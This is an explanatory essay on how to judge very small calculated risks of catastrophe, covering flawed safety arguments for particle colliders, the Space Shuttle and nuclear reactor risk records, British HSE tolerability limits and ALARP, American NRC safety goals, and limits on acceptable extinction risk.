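The physicists' limits on collider disasters, such as 2 in a billion per year for strangelets, hold only if the reasoning behind them contains no serious mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that this is true of every calculated risk, and that when the calculated probability is tiny, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the probability itself.

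Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that a safety report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. What people want to know is P(X), which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, you still think a catastrophe is unlikely, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This makes P(X), the total chance of catastrophe, just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about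 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

The same applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with the burning of the atmosphere. Such a report sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged.

The correction is worth making only when the calculated probability is small and the stakes are high. An extra chance of 1 in 100,000 raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%, but it doubles an estimate of 0.001%. An extra one-in-a-million chance can be ignored for a house fire but not for an event that would kill a billion people.

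Nobody has counted how often safety arguments are flawed, so Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 1 article in 16,000. A 2007 study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices that it is badly wrong. The comparison is rough, because physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers, and more than a third of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for misconduct rather than honest error.

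### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculation. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory, such as Newton's account of gravity. She then builds a model by deciding where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and whether to include the pull of the other planets. Finally, she does the calculation. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is adequate for an asteroid, but not for an electron in an atom.

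If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If an argument's theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and its model and calculation each have a 99% chance of being right, the argument has about a 2% chance of failing somewhere.

Ord and colleagues give Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how well it conducts heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not account for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity existed.

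The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in March 1954, went wrong because of a flawed model. The designers at Los Alamos, expert physicists who knew how dangerous the test was, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

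NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Calculation errors like this are common even where lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than nurses and have more time to check, but are not thousands of times better. They suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A search routine in Java's standard library had a bug that nobody found for nine years because it appeared only in very long lists.

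### Thirty steps to a safe collider

The limit of 2 in a billion per year on the risk of a strangelet disaster rests on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the calculated limit. But most flaws would not mean that the collider is dangerous. The possibility of a flaw adds more than 2 in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is more than about 1 in 1.5 million.

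Collider safety arguments have failed before. The American collider RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected that its safety report counted humanity's survival as evidence, although people who side with Leslie's prisoner would not call that a flaw. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) describes how the safety argument about black holes changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. In 2001, two groups of theorists found that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN answered in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate. The next year, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned the work on white dwarfs that its final review relied on. Physicists had to replace their argument twice, but they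 did not find that the collider was dangerous either time.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turned the formula around and asked how unlikely a flaw would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If l is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, then 6.5 billion × P(X) must be no more than l. P(X) is at least as large as its second term, so

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l

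They set l at 1,000 deaths as an illustration, which puts the limit for the left side at 1.5 in 10 million. They granted that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, so the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantial argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question, and wanted further work by a group that included people from outside physics.

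### What a flaw leaves behind

So the case against relying on CERN's report depends on P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. One objection is that a mistake in a report could just as easily mean the danger is smaller than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero leaves hardly any room for the truth to be lower.

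The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a better reason. Suppose an election model gives one candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model is flawed, you should move back towards what you believed before you saw it, which might be 50%. But in a lottery with a billion players, you would give a particular player a one in a billion chance even without a model, so you should not raise that chance just because you may have misunderstood how the lottery works.

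So if the argument is flawed, you are left with roughly your prior probability, the one you would have held without the report. The first example gave disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance if the argument failed, which assumes you would have thought the machine 1 in 1,000 likely to end the world before reading anything about its safety. If you would have said one in a million instead, the total would be only 2 in a billion, twice the report's figure.

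The reply about direction therefore holds, but Ord and colleagues' conclusion about the LHC requires a prior of at least 0.15%, which they do not defend. Many physicists would choose a much lower prior because earlier accelerators did no harm. A critic could answer that those machines ran at lower energies, and that nobody would have survived a catastrophe to record it. Some flaws in a safety argument also justify a risk estimate above the prior. Anyone who had relied on the 1999 assurance about black holes learned two years later that it had failed and that there was a specific way to make black holes.

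Johnson leaves the prior probability of disaster out of his main figure. He uses the error rates for scientific papers to put the chance that the LHC assessment is wrong at roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and says that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. The limit is that high only because it assumes that disaster is certain if the assessment is wrong. Johnson says that a mistaken assessment would not make the LHC dangerous, and he warns against confusing a limit with an estimate.

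He also reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists behind the white dwarf argument, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Mangano was referring to the probability that a particular white dwarf would still exist if the laws of nature allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, assuming his model of cosmic rays and stars is right. The chance that such a model contains a mistake is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the figure shows little more than that the evidence is strong if the model is right.

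### Pencils, lotteries and the argument itself

If no argument is ever certain, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel. As with Bob's lottery ticket, nothing favours one outcome over the other. This reasoning does not work for a machine when physicists have described how it might cause a disaster.

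Some physicists treated the LHC like the pencil. Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", because quantum mechanics gives almost any event some probability. Johnson calls this a straw man because the critics had a particular mechanism in mind. The same remark about dragons would apply equally to a debate over whether cigarettes cause cancer.

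Some very small probabilities can be trusted. Ord and colleagues, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, note that nobody could run a lottery if it were impossible to predict probabilities below one in a million. Lottery organisers can rely on such numbers because they design the draw to give every ticket the same chance, and they can check this against the results of many earlier draws.

Ord and colleagues' argument might itself be flawed, and they accept this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The other 10% still counts for one in a million, so the combined estimate is

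0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. This reply is correct, although it relies on a feature of averages that critics of any technology can also use. If you give 1% credence to somebody who says that a machine has a 1 in 10 chance of ending the world, the average comes to at least 1 in 1,000, however safe everyone else thinks it is. People who use the formula therefore need reasons for their small credences as well as for their large ones.

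### How a second argument helps

The risk from flawed arguments is much smaller if a second argument reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed is then 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the flaws add 1 in a billion to the total probability of disaster, compared with 1 in a million for a single argument.

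Independent arguments are hard to find. If one flaw in ten would ruin both arguments, both fail about once in 10,000 times, and the flaw term is one in 10 million. The second argument then reduces the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

Ord and colleagues praise the black hole analysis for including backup arguments of this kind. The first argument is that black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth's survival already counts against dangerous charged black holes. The evidence from old stars matters only if both of these arguments fail. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics and come from the same two authors.

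Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to demonstrate a danger. If a method also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with what happens. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely, but they give no data for this. An independent team may be hard to find, because by CERN's account half the world's particle physicists go there for their research.

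### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

Some machines, such as the Space Shuttle, have failed often enough for people to compare the estimated probability of failure with the actual rate. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the first accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

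If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record rules out the managers' estimate but supports the engineers' only roughly, because two losses are consistent with any constant rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

It is less clear what the managers had estimated. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), NASA's 1985 safety analysis gave 1 in 100,000 as the chance of one particular failure, a fracture in the case or joints of a booster rocket. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer still defended this number before Congress, saying it came from "engineering judgment" rather than statistics. A NASA official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* put the agency's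 estimate before Challenger at 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance of two losses would have been 1 in 11,000.

NASA had estimated these risks only because it planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter, and the government required an analysis. The first contractor found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed in between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that the Shuttle's boosters would be more reliable, and told the contractor to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster and to consider 1 in 10,000 as well. In 1983 a second contractor, working for the Air Force, found "no quantitative justification at all" for these numbers and put the rate at around 1 in 100.

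In this case, a committee set aside the record of past failures because it expected something better. A retraction rate cannot measure this kind of error. Ord and colleagues worry instead about honest experts who overlook something.

NASA had a reason to distrust such analysis. During the Apollo programme, a contractor calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home was below 5%. The head of NASA feared the effect of making the number public and ended the work. Apollo then landed on six of its seven attempts, so a calculated risk can also be much too high.

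In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Teri Hamlin used the final and most detailed model of the Shuttle to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and put the risk of the first at 1 in 12. A newspaper report from the same year, quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011), gave 1 in 9. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the two accidents made those causes obvious, and ended almost ten times lower than it began.

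At a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected two or three losses in those 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one loss or none was about 27%, so the reconstruction is plausible, but the flight record cannot confirm it.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) then repeated the comparison without what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They found that a thorough analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have produced an estimate about a fifth of the true risk. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 10,000. Dangers that a careful analyst would have missed account for only a factor of five of that error, and the remaining factor of 2,000 was avoidable.

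### Several estimates of one machine

One way to test a method of risk analysis is to have several teams assess the same plant separately and compare their results, which analysts call a benchmark exercise. Feynman found something like an accidental one for the Shuttle's main engines, whose chance of causing a failure different people had estimated as follows:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
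|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The highest estimate is up to 2,000 times the lowest. Feynman made his own rough check from the test record. In 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or a 1 in 500 chance per engine for each flight. He would not put the risk for the mission below 1 in 500, even before counting known but unsolved problems.

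NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and never lost one to its main engines. By the rule of three, that record excludes only loss rates above about 1 in 45 flights, so it doesn't refute any of the four estimates. NASA also changed the engines over the years, which makes the comparison even less exact.

The boosters failed once, on Challenger, in 270 individual booster flights. Feynman had thought careful work might bring their failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 270 lies between the two. But if the rate had been 1 in 1,000, as the committee assumed, there would still have been a 24% chance of at least one failure. The outcome therefore does not refute the committee's assumption, even though the reasons for it were poor.

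If teams in a benchmark exercise calculate the same probability and their answers differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them must be badly wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right, since teams that use the same list of possible accidents will all leave out the same ones.

### Counting reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full, detailed analysis of this kind. It predicted that the core of an American power reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2014, reactors around the world had run for about 15,000 years in total. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. This is one accident per 5,000 years of operation, four times the predicted rate.

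The ratio of the observed meltdown rate to the predicted one depends on how meltdowns are counted. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and counting them separately gives five melted cores and a rate nearly seven times the prediction. A statistician looking for independent events would count the three as one because they shared a cause, but someone living nearby might count each melted core. The study also described American reactors, and Three Mile Island was the only one of these accidents at an American reactor. On the other hand, the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which at the time would have suggested a rate ten times the prediction.

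Benjamin and colleagues add that only Fukushima came from a kind of danger analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments to show them what was happening, a problem the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that no risk analysis of the period covered. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 years, which is close to the prediction. Some people would class Fukushima with the other two, because analysts had underestimated the danger. Either way, people living near a plant need an estimate that includes the dangers nobody modelled.

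None of this firmly refutes the study. If its figure were right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 years of reactor operation would be about 4%. The reactor analysts probably underestimated the risk by a factor of between one and ten, a much smaller error than the Shuttle's managers made.

### Adding a margin

Benjamin and colleagues propose that engineers add a margin for risks they have not found. If a new technology is developed under heavy time pressure, and cost or schedule gets as much priority as safety, they suggest assuming that the hidden risk is about four times the known risk. The total is then about five times what the analyst calculated. The hidden risk could be nine times the known risk in an extreme rush, while the two might be equal for a familiar design and an unhurried organisation that puts safety first.

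They took most of these numbers from rockets. When the Soviet Union began launching its Soyuz family under intense pressure during the Cold War, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas rocket, it was about three times. The Delta rocket had little hidden risk at first because it was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, whose failures in five of its first ten launches had revealed most of its faults. In all these programmes, the chance of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each fault that an accident exposed. Benjamin and colleagues suggest dropping the margin after 125 flights if the failure rate has levelled off. Nobody could reduce the hidden part of an existential risk by fixing faults after accidents expose them.

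The margin is also a multiple of the known risk, because engineers who fix a known problem often remove unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, for instance, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids. A multiple makes sense when the known risk is 1 in 50. But adding steps to an argument to lower a calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion doesn't make a flaw in the argument less likely. A margin of four times the known risk would raise one in a billion to 5 in a billion, while the flaw term in Ord and colleagues' first example is 200 times larger than that.

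## How does accepting a risk differ from managing it?

Someone with the authority to accept a risk still has to decide whether to allow it, even when the estimate of the risk is good and includes a margin for error.

### Where acceptance enters

Risk management is the continuing work of finding, estimating, reducing and monitoring risks. Suppose a company stores chlorine in a tank near some houses. Its engineers identify what could go wrong, such as corrosion or a lorry hitting the tank. They analyse each possibility by estimating how likely a leak is and how many people live downwind. Then they evaluate the results against a standard to see which risks need attention, and treat those risks, perhaps by storing less chlorine. Finally, they monitor the tank, because metal corrodes and new families move in, and they repeat the process when something changes.

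However well the engineers manage the risk, a deadly leak remains possible as long as there is chlorine in the tank. The risk left after all the safeguards is called the residual risk, and accepting it means that someone with authority decides to go ahead despite that risk. The engineers can estimate the residual risk, and the directors can decide to risk the company's money, but neither can give permission on behalf of the neighbours, so a regulator or a parliament usually makes that decision.

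Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates deciding whether to accept a risk from deciding how to control it. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE still presents as its inspectors' approach, rejects the idea that a company may pursue any activity simply because measures exist to control the risks. For nuclear power, HSE considered only what safeguards the stations should have, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. In 1967, Britain refused to accept the risk of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, and banned it because exposure was so hard to control.

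Halving a risk is good management, but it does not by itself justify imposing the remaining half on other people. A driver who slows from 80 to 60 miles an hour outside a school has made the children safer, but he is still breaking the speed limit. The size of a reduction also depends on the starting point. If a chlorine company's first tank design was reckless, the company can truthfully report a 90% reduction in risk and still be running a tank that a more careful firm would not have built.

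### Consent, fairness and profit

The simplest justification for imposing a risk on someone is that they agreed to it. A steeplejack knows that he may fall, gets paid for the danger and can look for other work. People living beside the chlorine tank may never have heard of it, and their children are too young to consent. The steeplejack's consent is a weaker justification if his town has no other jobs.

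But if every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, one objector could stop a hospital from running ambulances. Hansson has suggested the weaker condition that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ambulances endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians can also call an ambulance when they need one. The chlorine company could try the same defence if its chlorine disinfects the town's water. That defence would be harder to make if all the chlorine went abroad and all the profit went to shareholders in another city.

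Averages can hide this kind of unfairness. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in Britain, a risk that HSE would normally regard as very low. HSE pursued gas safety anyway, partly because some landlords were saving money by skipping cheap checks on heating systems, which put their tenants, often young people, at risk.

### Limits inferred from what people already bear

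In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society accepts by looking at the risks it already took. His article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumed that people had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risks and benefits through long trial and error. He compared activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. He also found that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. His benchmark for nuclear power was the number of deaths caused by conventional electricity, which he estimated at about four a year for each million-kilowatt station.

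This method infers people's preferences from what they do instead of what they say. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, mention surveys as another way to learn them. Surveys have their own weakness, because people don't have to live with their answers.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option comes with benefits, costs and alternatives as well as a risk. A woman who drives 30 miles to work has accepted a job and a house, and the chance of a crash comes with them. If an equally cheap and convenient train started running, she might stop driving the next day, even though the chance of a crash hadn't changed. Her years of driving therefore don't show that the risk is acceptable in itself, let alone that a chemical company may add an equal one.

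Starr's assumption also turns whatever risks people have put up with into the standard for acceptable risk. Miners who breathed coal dust for generations may not have known that it harmed them, or may have had no power to refuse it.

Fischhoff's article *Acceptable Risk* (1994), which has the same title as the book, applied this reasoning to very small risks. Some regulators treat a risk below a certain level as too small to matter, whatever its source. Fischhoff replied that nobody should judge a risk without considering the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed. A one-in-a-million risk of death is worth accepting for a vaccine's protection, but you could reasonably object to the same risk from a neighbour who throws bricks off his roof, because you gain nothing from it.

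### The British limits

Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE notes that this use of "tolerable" was new. A tolerable risk is one that people bear to gain a benefit, provided that somebody controls it and reduces it where practicable.

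HSE classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. It would rule out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are as small as those people ignore in daily life, and tolerable risks lie between the two. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its advice on sites where a major accident could happen, traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, says the same idea is central to its decisions.

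For risks of death, HSE gives these guideline figures:

| Risk | Yearly chance | HSE's position |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| Accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| Death of a resident in most new housing near a hazardous site | 1 in 100,000 | HSE advises against building above this |
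| Death of anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |

A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing).

HSE defends the lowest figure by comparing it with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It adds that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering lifts, lights and life-support machines. HSE partly concedes Fischhoff's point by citing these benefits to explain why the risk is acceptable. Companies must still reduce a risk that falls below the line if they reasonably can.

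The housing figure shows why alternatives matter. HSE advises against building a new housing estate near a plant when the risk is a tenth of what it could tolerate for people who already live there. Refusing planning permission costs relatively little, while making an existing plant safer or moving a community may cost a great deal.

### Why 50 deaths have a limit of their own

Limits on individual risk cannot prevent all disasters. Suppose 5,000 people live near a chemical works that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 of them at random. Each resident's chance of dying is 1 in 100,000 a year, well below the limit for the public. But the accident is five times as likely as HSE's limit for 50 deaths allows.

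HSE based that limit on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where several large industrial installations stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The method resembles Starr's, except that identifiable people with authority had looked at this risk and accepted it. One decision about one island is still weak support for a national rule, and the residents might have decided differently.

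HSE directly applies the criterion only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium. These limits also do not simply extend to human extinction, especially because HSE considers some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, a company must keep a risk below the upper limit and also make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase takes its meaning from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Mr Edwards was walking along an underground road in a coal mine when a section of it collapsed and killed him. The Coal Board argued that shoring up the road would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides from the Barbados Labour Department.

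The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of such roads. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a note on the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner may leave out the precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. If the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the benefit, he must still take the precaution.

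Suppose 100 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by a machine. A barrier that costs £1 million and lasts 20 years would halve that chance. The number of deaths it can be expected to avert is

0.00005 × 100 people × 20 years = 0.1

The barrier therefore costs £1 million to avert an expected 0.1 deaths, or £10 million per death averted. In recent years, British government departments have valued preventing a death at roughly £2 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At that value, averting 0.1 deaths is worth £200,000, a fifth of what the barrier costs.

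Asquith did not say how many times greater than the benefit a cost must be before it is grossly disproportionate. The owner can leave the barrier out if the threshold is three times the benefit, but must build it if the threshold is ten times. HSE generally expects companies to spend proportionately more when the risk is close to the upper limit. If the 100 people are neighbours, their risk is exactly at the limit for the public, and the owner will struggle to justify leaving the barrier out. He has a better case if they are workers, because their risk is only a tenth of the limit for workers.

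If the owner builds the barrier, each person still has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying every year, and the expected toll over the 20 years is still 0.1 deaths. If the only barrier available costs £100 million, or £1 billion for each death averted, the owner need not build it, because the original risk is already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ALARP tests whether the owner has done enough, given what safeguards cost. A dangerous technology passes easily if nobody has invented an affordable way to make it safer, so HSE also needs an upper limit on risk.

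Most companies never do this calculation. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, such as a guard on a machine, whatever the calculated risk. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* lists detailed advice on ALARP for cases where good practice does not yet exist or where a disaster is possible. The company sets out its reasoning in a document, often a safety case.

When the company weighs the risk, it has to count danger to the local community as well as to its workers. But HSE expects it to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. That limit is sensible for a factory, which would otherwise have to document every trivial hazard. For a new technology, it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and the history of the early Shuttle flights suggests these can be a large part of the total risk.

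### The American safety goals

In 1954, the US Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear power but left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), early regulators judged reactors safe enough without stating how much risk remained, so they accepted a risk that nobody had measured. They had no method for calculating it until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

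In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a set of trial limits. Each had an upper level that the NRC would not accept and a lower one to aim for. The committee based the limits on cancer deaths on a comparison with the alternative, coal. Pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large reactor. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should never cause more than ten cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and should aim for fewer than two.

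It also proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. Someone who counts every death equally would reject this weighting.

The NRC's final policy, issued in 1986, left out this weighting. Under its two general goals, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year, the limit is 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within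 ten miles.

This is about 200 times stricter than the British limit for the public, which HSE treats as close to a ceiling and expects companies to go well below. The American figure, however, is a goal, and the NRC said that it did not replace the regulations and could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. Under the 1983 version of the policy, the NRC would also stop weighing the cost of further improvements once a plant met the goals, whereas a British company must keep considering what else is reasonably practicable.

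Neither of the American numerical goals depends on how many people live near the plant, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer goal in 1985. A reactor beside a village and one beside a large city can both meet the goals, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. The 1986 policy addresses large accidents indirectly, through a proposed guideline that a reactor should release a large amount of radioactive material less than once in a million years.

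### Risks that nobody decided to accept

A risk can also grow after someone has accepted it. The Space Shuttle's booster rockets used rubber O-rings to seal their joints against hot gas, and these seals failed on Challenger's last flight. The original design allowed for no gas damage to the rings, but the gas eroded them on several early flights. The Shuttle came back each time, and managers came to regard some erosion as normal. In one case the gas had burned to a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that this was no safety factor, because any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

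The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. NASA held a formal review before every flight, so officials did formally accept risks. But they tended to judge new damage by what earlier flights had survived, and each success made the next exception easier to approve. If a team tolerates 20% more damage each time, after ten increases it tolerates about six times as much as it did at the start, without anyone having approved a sixfold increase.

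HSE calls a risk tolerable only if companies review it periodically to check that it still meets the conditions for tolerability. Reviewers will notice gradual changes only if they compare the plant with how it was when the risk was accepted, rather than with how it was last year.

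## Could any level of existential risk be acceptable?

Regulators set risk limits for factories and reactors with local accidents in mind. Kent asked what limit would make sense for an accident that killed everyone.

### 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their main limit on the strangelet risk, 2 in 100 million over ten years, safe and stringent. Kent multiplied this limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He was confident that no government would have let RHIC run if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths.

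Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone, with an expected toll of 120 deaths, is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, and that sensible people do not prefer a gamble to a certain loss with the same average. On that reasoning, a risk to everyone is negligible only if it is far below 1 in 6 billion. Although the true risk from RHIC may well have been zero, Kent thinks a laboratory that offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is exactly at that limit.

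Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the limit and led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent cites this remark as a reason to doubt the risk expertise of scientists whom an institution has chosen to defend its experiments.

Kent also compared the limit with British policy on burying nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly chance of a natural event that could seriously harm people near a site to be below 1 in a million. Kent took such an event to kill about five people. The policy therefore tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and the chance of killing 6 billion people that has the same expected toll is

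(10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year

or roughly 1 in 10¹⁵. Kent concludes that an acceptable risk of extinction must be much lower still, even if future people count for nothing. RHIC's limit of 2 in a billion per year is about 2 million times too high.

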